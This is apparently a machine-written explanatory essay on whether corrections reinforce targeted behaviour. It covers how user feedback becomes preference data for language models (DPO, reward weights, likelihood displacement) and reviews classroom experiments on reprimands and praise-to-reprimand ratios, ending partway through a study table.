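# Whether human corrections reinforce the behaviour they target: ratio and timing of feedback in preference data

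## What a correction is and what it would mean for it to reinforce a behaviour

A correction is feedback that marks a behaviour as wrong, with or without showing what should replace it. People who give corrections normally expect the behaviour to become rarer. Sometimes it continues as before, and sometimes the correction reinforces it, which means the correction makes it more frequent. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write text by choosing one word or word fragment (a token) after another according to learned probabilities. Whether corrections reinforce behaviour matters in practice for these models because developers train them on human feedback, and users complain far more often than they praise.

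Suppose a user asks an assistant for a list of meetings with the day written before the month, but the assistant puts the month first. The user replies, "That is wrong, do it this way: 7 October." Month-first dates are the target behaviour, meaning the behaviour the user wants to make rarer. A developer can turn this correction into several kinds of training data.

The simplest record of a correction is a rejected response. The developer keeps the faulty list and a mark that it was bad, such as a click on a thumbs-down button, but nothing to show what would have been better. The developer can also give the list a negative reward, a number whose size expresses how bad the answer was. If a corrected list exists, the two lists form a preference pair: two responses to the same prompt (the text the model answers), one marked as preferred or "chosen" and the other as dispreferred or "rejected".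 Alternatively, the developer can keep the whole transcript, with the error, the complaint and the repair in their original order.

A single correction can supply several of these at once. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, consider writing assistants whose users edit the drafts they get. The edited text can serve as an example to imitate, the edited and original drafts can form a preference pair, and the amount of editing can serve as a cost, or negative reward. They prove that these uses have different trade-offs. For example, a user in a hurry may fix only half of what is wrong with a draft. Imitation then teaches the unfixed half as if it were right, while the preference pair shows only that the edited draft is better than the original. Imitation also leaves the original draft out of the data, so nothing in the training marks it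 as wrong.

Most users don't write out the full corrected answer, so Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model rewrite the criticised answers using the users' feedback, and paired each rewrite with its original. They discarded rewrites that a scoring model rated below the originals. A check like this is needed because revisions can fail. The annotator guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) list revisions that ignore the complaint, meet only one of two requests, or fix the reported problem but break something else. The answer that follows a complaint in a transcript may therefore also be wrong.

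How much of an answer a correction affects also depends on the form of the data. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that the answer should have been YES or NO only. A thumbs-down would count against the whole answer. The paper's method instead compares the probability the model gives each token with and without the objection in its context, and uses the difference as the training signal. This presumably penalizes the words after "YES" but not "YES" itself.

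### Reinforcement and punishment as effects

In Chapter 12 of *Science and Human Behavior*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner calls a stimulus a positive reinforcer if presenting it strengthens the behaviour it depends on. Whatever the giver intended, a consequence is reinforcement if it makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, and punishment if it makes that behaviour less frequent.

A response to a behaviour counts as punishment if the behaviour then decreases and as reinforcement if it increases, whether or not the response is painful. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a review of objections to applied behaviour analysis (a family of therapies based on these principles), gives the example of a driver who parks across two spaces and hears a passerby say "That's inconsiderate." If the driver does it less often afterwards, the remark was punishment. By the same logic, if the driver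 does it more often out of spite, the remark was reinforcement. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* notes that even a kiss can be a punisher if the behaviour it follows declines.

Colombo dos Santos and Carvalho Neto contrast this functional account, which they trace to Azrin and Holz (1966) among others, with a procedural one in Skinner's 1953 book. The procedural account defines punishment as adding something aversive or taking away something the learner likes. A scolding that a child would rather avoid is then punishment whether or not it reduces the behaviour. On the functional account, a punishment that reinforces the behaviour is a contradiction in terms, so it helps to use the neutral word "correction" for the act and measure its effect separately.

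The word "negative" is also ambiguous. In psychology, as *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* explains, positive and negative refer to adding or removing a stimulus, so negative reinforcement makes a behaviour *more* frequent. For example, a dog that sits to stop the pull on its collar will sit more often. Machine-learning writers often use "negatively reinforce" to mean the opposite, making a behaviour less frequent. A negative reward in a training program is a number that somebody assigned, and it is punishment only if the behaviour then becomes rarer.

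Even with the definition fixed, the claim that a correction "reinforced" something can mean different things. In the plainest sense, the target behaviour becomes more likely, so after training on the complaint the assistant puts the month first more often. The claim can also mean that month-first dates become rarer but another unwanted behaviour becomes more common, such as leaving the dates out or giving each one in three formats. Or it can mean that the whole sequence of error, correction and repair becomes more likely, so that the assistant writes the month first, apologises and then rewrites the list. Someone who counts only correct final answers will record that last outcome as an improvement, although the error is as common as ever.

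To tell these apart, an experimenter has to look at first attempts as well as final ones, and at what the learner does instead of the target behaviour. The experimenter must also compare this learner with one that had the same training without the corrections. People correct what they see often, so frequent behaviour and frequent corrections will occur together even if the corrections have no effect.

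In a classroom, a reprimand can reinforce the behaviour it targets because it also gives the student the teacher's attention. This can't happen in training, where an update only changes the model's parameters. If the target behaviour becomes more frequent after an update, the cause must be in the data or in how the update is calculated.

### From feedback to probabilities

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how probable each response to a prompt is. Those probabilities are the model's policy. Training changes the parameters in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which some score improves fastest.

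Policy-gradient training is the most direct way to use a reward. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes it for a feature of the code editor Cursor that proposes a programmer's next edit. The model acts with some randomness, the program notes which actions earned high or low reward, and the update makes the former more probable and the latter less so. The rule behind this is

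gradient of average reward = average of [ R(s, a) × gradient of log π(a | s) ],

where s is the situation, a the action, R the reward and π(a | s) the probability of that action in that situation. In words: for each action the model took, find the parameter change that would make the action more likely, and multiply it by the reward. A positive reward gives a step in that direction, a negative reward a step the other way, and a reward of zero no step at all.

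A negative reward on the month-first list lowers that list's probability. Probabilities sum to one, so the lost probability must go to other responses, but the negative reward contains no information about which ones.

People can't score every response a model produces in training, so developers often train a second model, a reward model, to do it. Lambert (2025) gives the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model and optimise the language model for that score.

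The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out. Each response gets a score r, and the chance that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. A rejected answer therefore gets a lower score than its rival rather than an absolute penalty, and a bad answer that beat a worse one gets the higher score.

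Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] ).

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the dispreferred one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before the preference training. The logarithms are natural, and β > 0 sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Training averages this loss over all the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues describe the update as pushing the probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, with bigger steps for pairs that the model ranks the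 wrong way round.

The loss itself depends only on the gap between the two terms in the square brackets. Some invented numbers with β = 1 make this concrete, with the user's corrected list as y⁺ and the month-first list as y⁻:

| | Corrected list (y⁺) | Original list (y⁻) | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Corrected up, original down | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
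| Both down | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Both up | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The loss is the same in the last three rows. In the bottom row, the list the user rejected has become 50% more likely, yet by this measure the training has gone as well as in the row everyone would want. Real responses of any length have tiny probabilities, which leaves plenty of room for both probabilities in a pair to move in the same direction. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the gap, and calls the case in which the preferred response loses probability "likelihood displacement". The loss also concerns two exact texts, whereas a target behaviour is a whole class of texts, so this list could become rarer while month-first dates became more common elsewhere.

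### What ratio and timing can mean

The praise-to-reprimand ratio is the number of approving remarks divided by the number of disapproving ones over some period. Jin and colleagues provide figures for a similar ratio in chat assistants. They used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Renewed attempts at a request with feedback on the answer made up 26.51% of messages, and praise made up 1.25%, or about 21 such attempts for every message of praise. This overstates the disapproval because the larger category includes users who merely add a clarification, but that probably doesn't account for the whole imbalance. Preference pairs don't preserve the imbalance, because every pair contains one approved and one disapproved response, however annoyed or pleased the user was.

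Ratio can also refer to the weights that a developer gives to approval and disapproval. Counts of each do not show what a model will learn unless the weights are known, because the weights can reverse the effect of the counts. Jain illustrates the Cursor system with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is positive whenever p is above 25%. If programmers accept a suggestion 30 times in 100, the acceptances add 22.5 points and the rejections subtract 17.5, so training favours showing it even though most of the feedback was rejection. This is deliberate, and the reward in use is more complicated. With weights of 1 and −1, the threshold would be 50% and training would favour not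 showing the same suggestion.

Timing can also mean the delay between an act and its consequence, as in animal training. In an example from a Macmillan psychology textbook, a dog that gets its treat five or ten minutes after sitting would not easily learn to sit. Immediate consequences normally teach best, except when learners can connect a distant result to its cause, like a student working for an exam in two weeks. This kind of delay hardly applies to training from stored conversations, because the log keeps the answer next to the feedback, and a complaint that comes a day late can still be matched to the right answer.

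A correction can be attached to the wrong response, and timing here means the correction's position in the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats feedback as a comment on the most recent response, though it acknowledges that a user may want an earlier one revised. It also gives feedback at every position the same importance, even though a demand for revision and a confirmation that the job is done have different roles. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of language models, avoids part of the problem by using pairs of conversations that differ only in the last turn, so the preferred one can only be better in that turn.

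The counts also depend on where in the conversation a message comes. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, 83.15% of user messages after the fifth turn were renewed attempts with feedback. The average conversation lasted 2.54 turns, so many of the users who got what they wanted had presumably left by then, and the high percentage doesn't show that corrections cause errors.

Finally, timing can mean the age of the data relative to the model. Data from the current version of a model are on-policy, and data from an older version or another source are off-policy. The policy-gradient rule above holds only for actions sampled from the policy being trained, and a single update makes earlier samples off-policy. Cursor addressed this with speed. Jain says that releasing a new version to users and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Preference pairs can be far older, since developers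 may take them from a fixed dataset, and in Misra and colleagues' setting the user wrote half of each pair. A correction in old data may concern an answer that the model has already stopped giving. Training on it can then do little to make that answer rarer, and may mainly affect other answers that resemble it.

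## Classroom experiments on whether reprimands increase misbehaviour

Much of the advice teachers get about praise and reprimands goes back to a few classroom experiments of the 1960s, as Gable, Hester and colleagues note in *Back to Basics* (2009). In several of these, the psychologist Wesley Becker and his colleagues asked teachers to change how often they praised or reprimanded children, and measured how the children behaved.

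The clearest case of a correction that seemed to backfire is the "sit down" study by Madsen, Becker, Thomas, Koser and Plager (1968). According to a short account in Baker, Moola and Willoughby's *The Elimination of a Child's Disruptive Behaviour in the Classroom* (1978), children in a first-grade class stood up more often as the teacher told them to sit down more often. *The cycle of criticism* (Understanding Special Education, 2010), a set of notes on a 1971 textbook by Becker, Siegfried Engelmann and Don Thomas, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment.

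At the start, about three children were out of their seats at each 10-second check, and the teachers said "sit down" about 7 times in 20 minutes. The researchers then asked the teachers to say it 27.5 times in 20 minutes, and the children stood up more. They stood up less when the teachers went back to fewer commands, and more when the commands increased again. Finally, the researchers asked the teachers to praise children who were sitting and working, and the number out of their seats fell to about two. The notes give no figure for standing in the phases with frequent commands, so the size of that effect can't be determined from them.

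The correction "Sit down" specifies what to do instead of standing. First-graders understand that instruction and know how to sit, so the extra standing can't have come from a lack of information about the right behaviour.

Frequent commands could also increase the number of times children stand up without increasing the time they spend standing. A child who sits when told can stand up again a minute later, while a child who isn't told to sit may stay up for ten minutes. Counting how many children are standing at each check avoids this problem, as long as the observers used that count throughout.

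### The reversal design

In a reversal design, researchers measure a behaviour under ordinary conditions, change one thing, undo the change, and usually make it again. They compare the class with itself, so it doesn't matter that some classes are rowdier than others.

If the teachers had only gone from few commands to many, standing might have risen because a holiday was coming or because the lessons had become duller. Such a cause could easily coincide with one switch, but it is less likely to appear, disappear and return just as the teachers change what they say. If standing had been drifting for unrelated reasons, with an even chance of rising or falling at each switch, it would have a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight, chance of moving in the predicted direction at all three switches between few and many commands. That is weak evidence by itself. The main evidence in such a study comes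 from many days of counts within each phase, which show whether the level jumps at the switch and then stays there.

Researchers need to control what the teacher does because pupils' behaviour also affects the teacher's. In one experiment, two students' disruptive behaviour changed according to a plan that their fifth-grade teacher did not know about, and the teacher's behaviour towards them changed in response. Observing ordinary lessons therefore cannot show whether reprimands cause disruption or result from it.

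A reversal with a single class can show that something about the changed phase affected those children, but not how common the effect is in other classes or which part of the change caused it. A teacher who says "sit down" every 44 seconds also interrupts the children who are working and has less time to teach them. Either could make a class restless even if no child wanted the teacher's attention. The design also requires a behaviour that can return to its old level, such as standing up. It wouldn't work for learning to read, because children don't forget how to read when the lessons stop.

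### The criticism trap

Becker and his co-authors explained the effect with what their textbook calls the criticism trap. A child stands up, and the teacher looks over and says "sit down". If the child finds the teacher's attention rewarding, standing up becomes more likely later in the lesson. But the child sits down for the moment, and this immediate result makes the teacher more likely to give the command next time. The standing and the commands then increase each other.

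In this loop, the teacher's use of commands is negatively reinforced because a command removes something unpleasant, while the child's behaviour is positively reinforced by attention. Understanding Special Education describes "sit down" as both a reinforcer for standing up and a signal to stop. The teacher can easily see children sit down because they do so straight away, but would notice the reinforcement only by counting how often children stand over days or weeks, which few teachers do.

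So a teacher who judges the command to sit down by whether the child sits will think it works. This is the same mistake as judging an assistant by its corrected answers and ignoring its first attempts.

The textbook also describes a boy called Peter, whose mother could not control him. His behaviour didn't improve when she scolded him, but it did when she gave attention to good behaviour and responded to bad behaviour with time out, a period in which he could earn no rewards. This fits the explanation, but time out is itself a punishment, so Peter's case gives no reason to think that punishment in general backfires.

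A better test of the attention hypothesis would keep the total amount of attention constant and change only which behaviour it follows. One classroom treatment came close. The target children got as much teacher attention as before, but more of it followed work on the task. Their behaviour improved significantly, while untreated children in the same classes showed no significant change. This suggests that the timing of attention matters, but it doesn't show that the earlier reprimands had been increasing the misbehaviour, because the extra attention to work could have produced the improvement by itself.

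### Tripling disapproval in a well-behaved class

Thomas, Becker and Armstrong (1968) tried to produce disruption in a well-behaved class. The class had 28 children in the middle years of a public primary school, according to the original abstract, which appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *Production and elimination of disruptive classroom behavior by systematically varying teacher's behavior*. Observers watched a sample of 10 children each day and also recorded the teacher's behaviour. Approval included praise, smiles and friendly contact, and disapproval included verbal reprimands and physical restraint.

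Disruption rose each time the teacher withdrew approval. In another phase the teacher tripled the usual amount of disapproval, and disruption rose again, especially in the categories for moving about and making noise.

Thomas and colleagues took the first result to mean that approval had been reinforcing good behaviour. This is a reasonable reading because the effect returned whenever approval stopped. The result for disapproval is harder to interpret. Van Houten and colleagues (1982), in *An Analysis of Some Variables Influencing the Effectiveness of Reprimands*, argued that the Thomas data, when examined closely, do not support the conclusion that reprimands increased the behaviours they followed.

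Even the short accounts of the study support this doubt. In Becker's textbook account of what seems to be the same class, the researchers told the teacher both to stop praising and to criticise off-task behaviour. Removing the praise was enough to raise disruption without any extra criticism. Isolating the effect of the reprimands requires comparing two phases without praise, one with the usual disapproval and one with triple disapproval. Anyone who compares the triple-disapproval phase with the ordinary, praised class will wrongly attribute disruption caused by the missing praise to the reprimands.

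Even a clean comparison of that kind would only concern the class as a whole. For a reprimand to reinforce talking, a child who is reprimanded for talking has to talk more afterwards. Noise across a daily sample of 10 children could also rise because the reprimands distracted children who had been working quietly, or because the class came to dislike the teacher. Both would be bad results of reprimanding too much, but neither is reinforcement of the target behaviour.

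### When reprimands reduced disruption

Van Houten and colleagues also ran three experiments on what makes reprimands effective. In the first, verbal reprimands reduced disruptive behaviour more when the teacher added eye contact and a firm grasp of the student. In the second, reprimands from close by worked better than those from across the room. In the third, reprimanding one student also reduced the disruptive behaviour of a student sitting nearby.

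These results fit poorly with the view that reprimands generally reinforce misbehaviour through attention. A teacher who walks over, looks a child in the eye and takes hold of the child's shoulder gives far more attention than one who calls out from the blackboard. If attention had been the main thing sustaining these students' disruptive behaviour, the closer and more intense reprimand should have made it worse. The effect on the neighbour is also hard to explain by attention, since the neighbour received no reprimand. The neighbour plausibly took the other child's reprimand as a warning.

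Gable and colleagues cite the paper when recommending that teachers make specific requests within three feet of the student and after establishing eye contact. They add that other specialists would reserve eye contact for praise, and they doubt that the older rules suit classrooms with more varied cultural norms. These experiments show that a reprimand can act as a punisher, meaning that it reduces the behaviour it follows, and that its effect depends on how the teacher delivers it, but they do not establish that close reprimands reduce misbehaviour in every child.

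### What happens when teachers ignore misbehaviour

If a teacher's attention keeps misbehaviour going, the misbehaviour should decline once the teacher stops reacting to it. Psychologists call this extinction, the gradual decline of a behaviour that no longer brings the consequence that reinforced it. The deliberate use of extinction in classrooms is called planned ignoring.

In a 1968 study separate from the one on "sit down", Madsen, Becker and Thomas tested the effects of rules, ignoring and approval on two second-graders and one kindergarten child who had shown behaviour problems. *Rules, Praise, and Ignoring* (2013), a summary from the National Institute for Direct Instruction, describes the procedure. After a baseline, the teachers introduced classroom rules, then ignored inappropriate behaviour, then combined ignoring with approval of appropriate behaviour. In the second-grade class,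 they later returned to the original conditions as a reversal.

Madsen, Becker and Thomas found that rules alone had little effect and that ignoring misbehaviour gave inconsistent results. Ignoring misbehaviour while showing approval for good behaviour was very effective, and the teachers and observers also reported significant changes in the behaviour of the whole class. The researchers concluded that approval was probably the key to managing a classroom.

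The inconsistent result for ignoring matters most here, because ignoring removes the attention that, according to the criticism trap, reinforces misbehaviour. The attention hypothesis could still be right. The teachers may have failed to ignore consistently, which is difficult when a child is hitting someone. Other children may have supplied the attention, for example by laughing. Behaviour under extinction can also get worse before it gets better, so a short phase may end too early to show the improvement. But under any of these explanations, a teacher can't count on reducing misbehaviour just by withholding reprimands.

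The study also can't show what approval would have done by itself, because approval always came after the rules and together with ignoring.

Ignoring, like a bare reprimand, also fails to teach the child what to do. Gable and colleagues recommend the fair-pair rule, under which a teacher who uses one strategy to reduce a problem behaviour uses another to teach an acceptable substitute. They also distinguish students who lack a skill from those who have it but see no reason to use it, and from those who are too angry, frustrated or tired to use it. Only the first group needs teaching. In the "sit down" study, the children already had the skill, and the teachers got the best results by giving them a reason to use it.

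### Functional analysis

Most of these disagreements come from asking what reprimands do to children in general. From the 1980s, psychologists could test what a particular child gets out of a particular behaviour. In *Toward a Functional Analysis of Self-Injury*, Iwata and colleagues (1982) studied nine young people with developmental disabilities who hurt themselves, for example by hitting their heads. They repeatedly observed each person in short sessions under different conditions and recorded how often self-injury occurred in each condition.

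In the attention condition, an experimenter ignored the person until they self-injured, then expressed concern or disapproval. In the demand condition, the experimenter set tasks and paused them whenever the person self-injured. In the alone condition, the person was in a room by themselves with nothing to play with. The control was a play condition with toys, attention and no demands.

A high rate in the attention condition suggests that attention reinforces the behaviour. If the rate is highest under demands, the likely reinforcer is escape from the task. If it is highest when the person is alone, the behaviour probably produces its own reward, such as a sensation. Six of the nine people showed consistently more self-injury in one condition, though not all in the same one.

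The attention condition tests whether reprimanding a behaviour increases it. It does for some people, but for others reprimands make little difference because they have nothing to do with why the behaviour happens.

The same reprimand can increase or reduce misbehaviour, depending on what else the pupil gets from misbehaving and whether the pupil wants the reprimand or would rather avoid it. When a teacher says "Stop that at once" to a pupil who calls out during arithmetic, calling out will probably increase if the pupil wanted the teacher's attention. If the pupil wanted to get out of arithmetic, being sent into the corridor rewards calling out, but having to finish the exercise does not. If the pupil was trying to amuse the class, the reprimand may have no effect or may make the joke funnier. A pupil who called out in a careless moment and dislikes being told off will probably do it less.

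Gable and colleagues cite Brophy (1981), who argued that praise, too, does not always reinforce the behaviour it follows. Praise may even be counterproductive with a student who does not want to please the teacher. The review by Gable and colleagues also describes long-running conflicts in which a student gives in only to end an unpleasant exchange, or confronts the teacher until the teacher backs off. When the teacher backs off, the student escapes the demand, which reinforces the defiance.

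This also helps interpret the class totals in the earlier studies. In a class of 30, frequent commands might increase standing in five children who want attention and reduce it in the other 25. Depending on the size of the two effects, the total could rise even if most of the class responded as the teacher hoped, or fall even if reprimands made a few children's behaviour worse. Neither the "sit down" study nor the Thomas study tested what individual children got from their behaviour, so we can't tell from either whether this happened.

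Functional analysis also has limits. Its sessions are brief and artificial, and Iwata and colleagues studied severe self-injury in people with disabilities, which is very different from chatting in a primary school. One behaviour may also have several causes. A child might call out for attention in the morning and to avoid work in the afternoon.

### A boy who got attention only for misbehaving

Baker and colleagues studied an eight-year-old pupil in a Dublin class of 47 boys. Their study shows both why the attention hypothesis is appealing and why it is difficult to prove. They asked the teacher to ignore the boy's disruptive acts and praise good behaviour. An observer recorded his behaviour and the teacher's reactions in 20-minute sessions: six before the intervention, six during it, and four about three months later.

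On the first day she instead scolded him and shouted "sit down" whenever he stood up, and his shouting and off-task behaviour increased. From the second day she ignored the disruption and praised him for working. The table gives average hourly rates of each behaviour, with the teacher's hourly responses to it in brackets.

| Behaviour | Before | Intervention | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
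| Off task | 30.0 (3.0) | 12.0 (0.6) | 9.6 (4.8) |
| Out of seat | 24.6 (2.4) | 12.6 (0.6) | 11.4 (1.8) |
| Disobeying | 10.8 (1.8) | 3.0 (0.6) | 3.0 (2.4) |
| Shouting out | 19.8 (5.4) | 13.8 (3.6) | 21.0 (7.8) |
| Aggression | 10.5 (0.5) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| On task | 16.8 (0.0) | 46.2 (20.4) | 50.4 (24.0) |
| In seat | 28.8 (0.0) | 39.0 (0.6) | 48.6 (0.0) |
| Complying | 19.8 (2.4) | 21.0 (7.8) | 18.0 (6.0) |

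Baker and colleagues concluded that the teacher's disapproval had been reinforcing the disruption. The improvement was large, but the study doesn't firmly support that conclusion. The teacher began ignoring misbehaviour and praising work on the same day. The boy had also got a permanent seat the day before, after the teacher had repeatedly moved him. The study had no reversal phase, and only one observer recorded the behaviour, so nobody could check the counts.

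Aggression is the weakest case for their explanation. The baseline rates amount to about 21 aggressive acts and one reprimand in two hours of observation. Occasional rewards can keep a behaviour going, and the boy may have been reprimanded more often during the rest of the day. But the aggression seems at least as likely to have had another cause, such as the reactions of the boys he hit.

Three months later, the teacher was again reprimanding him, about 17 times an hour in total compared with 13 at the start, if each response counts once. She now responded to half of his off-task acts, up from a tenth, and to 80% of his disobedience, up from 17%. Yet he was off task only a third as often as before the intervention, and disobeyed less than a third as often. If her disapproval had been enough to reinforce these behaviours, they should have come back.

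The difference was that he now also got about 30 approving responses an hour, up from 2.4. This fits a narrower claim in Baker and colleagues' discussion, that scolding is a reinforcer when a child has no other way to get the teacher's attention. Gable and colleagues likewise apply the point only to some students, for whom disapproval is better than no attention at all.

The exception was shouting, which fell during the intervention but was slightly above its original level three months later. The teacher also reprimanded shouting more often than any other behaviour. Her reprimands may still have reinforced it, or she may have reprimanded it more because shouting is hard to ignore. To distinguish these explanations, she would have had to keep her praise constant and vary only how often she reprimanded him for shouting.

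## How much praise per reprimand, and how soon: classroom and training studies

In the Dublin study, the teacher's praise-to-reprimand ratio rose from about 1:5 before the intervention to nearly 2:1 three months after it. Advice for teachers often sets a target ratio, usually 3:1, 4:1 or 5:1. These targets are based on the assumption that raising the ratio improves behaviour and that reaching a particular value makes a special difference.

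### The ratio in 151 elementary classrooms

Caldarella, Larsen and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of teachers’ praise-to-reprimand ratios on elementary students’ on-task behaviour*, looked for both effects in data on 2,536 pupils in 19 American schools. Observers made about 16 visits of 20 minutes to each class, at the time of day the teacher found behaviour most difficult. They counted praise, such as "Way to go, Robyn!", and reprimands, such as "Kevin, I told you to stop throwing paper." They did not count remarks like "No, that's not it," so the study covers corrections of conduct but leaves out most corrections of wrong answers.

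The observer also checked each row or cluster of pupils every 30 seconds and scored it as on task only if every pupil in it was. Under this strict measure, a group of five pupils who each work 92% of the time, independently of one another, would be scored as on task at only 66% of the checks. The average score in the study was 65%, so the typical pupil was probably on task much more often than that.

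Caldarella and colleagues expressed the ratio as praise divided by praise plus reprimands, which also works for a teacher who gives no reprimands. On this scale, a praise-to-reprimand ratio of 1:1 is 0.5, 3:1 is 0.75 and 4:1 is 0.8. The class averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.87, or about 1:20 to 7:1.

Classes with a higher share of praise were more often on task, with a correlation of 0.52. In a regression, going from no praise to nothing but praise raised the predicted on-task score by 29 percentage points. The relation was roughly linear, so moving from a praise-to-reprimand ratio of 1:3 to 1:1 adds about 7 points, from 1:1 to 3:1 another 7, and from 3:1 to 4:1 only 1.5.

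To look for a threshold, the researchers added the square of the praise share to the regression, which allows the line to bend. The bend was not statistically significant. This does not support a target of 3:1 or 4:1, but the test was weak because a squared term detects gradual curves better than sudden steps. Teachers also reached 3:1 only with the help of CW-FIT, the classroom programme the researchers were evaluating, so few classes were above the supposed threshold. Caldarella and colleagues accept that a larger and more varied sample might reveal a threshold.

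The 29 points are also hard to interpret because the regression included the numbers of praises and reprimands as separate variables. A teacher who gives six of each in 20 minutes could reach 3:1 by adding 12 praises or dropping four reprimands. The regression subtracts 0.34 points for each extra praise and 0.55 for each extra reprimand, so it predicts a gain of about 3 points if she praises more and about 10 if she reprimands less. The figure for reprimands is too uncertain to take literally, but the example shows that two classes with the same ratio can have quite different predictions.

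### The middle-school study

The same group later studied 28 classes in five middle schools. At the start, the teachers praised about once in 20 minutes and reprimanded six to nine times. The researchers then trained half of the teachers in a version of CW-FIT. Across all the classes, the predicted on-task score was 55 points higher when teachers gave only praise than when they gave none (95% confidence interval 34 to 75). The researchers again found no sign of a threshold.

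Brigham Young University's press release on this study, *Praising middle school students improves on-task behavior by up to 70%*, reports a 60–70% improvement when teachers praised at least as often as they reprimanded. This overstates the result, because a teacher who goes from no praise to a 1:1 ratio covers only half of the scale, which corresponds to about 27 percentage points.

The programme may also explain part of the larger slope. On-task behaviour correlated at 0.89 with the praise share and at 0.86 with being in a CW-FIT class, so the classes with the most praise must largely have been the ones in the programme. The researchers adjusted for this, but 28 classes are not many for separating two such closely related variables. They also found that at-risk pupils had better grades in classes with more praise, but the same teachers gave both the praise and the grades.

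Pupils can also be off task without being disruptive, for example when they daydream. In 2019 the group had compared 311 elementary pupils at risk of emotional and behavioural disorders with 229 classmates. At higher ratios of praise to reprimands, the at-risk pupils were more engaged, but their classmates were not. The ratio was unrelated to disruption in either group. In the middle schools the two were related, and at-risk pupils were less disruptive in classes with more praise. For reprimands aimed at disruption, the evidence on the ratio is therefore less consistent than the on-task figures suggest.

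### Well-behaved classes get more praise

A teacher has more to praise in a calm class and more to reprimand in a rowdy one. This alone could produce the relation that Caldarella and colleagues found. Suppose two teachers each praise one in ten good moments and reprimand one in ten bad ones. In the first class, 80 of every 100 moments are good, so the teacher gives eight praises and two reprimands, a ratio of 4:1. In the second class, 50 are good, and the ratio is 1:1. More classes like these would all lie on a straight line with no threshold, even if nothing the teachers said had any effect.

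The data came from a trial in which the researchers randomly assigned the CW-FIT programme, but not the ratios. In this programme teachers explain the social skills they expect, divide the class into teams, and use a timer to decide when to award points that count towards rewards. They are also supposed to praise good behaviour. Comparing the 79 classes in the programme with the 72 others can show whether the whole package works. However, the slope of the line within each group depends on ratios that arose from how the teachers and pupils behaved.

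Ratios also differ between groups of pupils. According to a researcher named Herman in The Hechinger Report's *Proof points putting praise to the test*, Black students from kindergarten to third grade received 1.8 reprimands for every praise, while white students received 1.5 praises for every reprimand. These figures alone can't show how much of the gap comes from teachers treating the same behaviour differently. But anything that affects both how teachers treat a class and how well the class works could create a correlation between the two. Caldarella and colleagues adjusted for the share of pupils on free or reduced-price school lunches, which captures only some of these differences.

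The ratio and behaviour do not always change together either. Caldarella and colleagues describe a social-skills programme, studied by Utley and Obiakor, in which on-task behaviour rose from 71% to 87% although the ratio stayed near 1:1. Sutherland and Wehby had teachers evaluate their own praise, and the average ratio rose from 2:1 to 6:1. Students gave more correct answers at first, but that gain did not last, even though the ratio was still 6:1 later.

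### Experiments that raised the ratio

Stronger evidence requires changing the ratio deliberately. White did this in *Demonstration of the Effects of an Increased Praise Ratio on Student On-Task Behavior* (2010), noting that the recommended ratios rested on correlations or on side results of studies with other aims. She used simple training to help teachers improve their ratios and measured the on-task behaviour of their whole classes. Every teacher's ratio improved, and on-task behaviour increased in every class.

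Pisacreta and colleagues did something similar in 2011 with three middle-school classes. They began the change at a different time in each class (a multiple-baseline design), which, like a reversal, makes it unlikely that any improvement is a coincidence. Disruption fell significantly as the ratio of praise to reprimands rose from almost zero to just over 1:1.

These experiments are evidence that teachers can improve behaviour by changing how they respond to it, but it is less clear that the ratio is what matters. A teacher looking for something to praise has to watch the class more closely, and the pupils learn from her praise what she expects. Both could help even if she reprimanded as often as before. The ratio also rises whether she praises more or reprimands less, so to find out which one helps, an experimenter must hold the other constant.

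### Removing the reprimands

The psychologist Susan O'Leary and her colleagues varied the ratio of praise to reprimands and the timing separately. In *Effects of Reprimands and Praise on Appropriate Behavior in the Classroom*, Acker and O'Leary (1987) studied nine children with behavioural and academic difficulties in a summer reading class. They had expected praise and reprimands together to work better than reprimands alone. The teacher kept her reprimands calm, quiet, specific and immediate. The table gives the average number of remarks to each child in 25 minutes, and how often the children were on task.

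| Phase | Days | Praise | Reprimands | On task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprimands only | 5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 75% |
| Reprimands and some praise | 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 75% |
| Reprimands and more praise | 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 76% |
| Neither | 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Praise only | 4 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 51% |
| Praise and reprimands | 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 80% |

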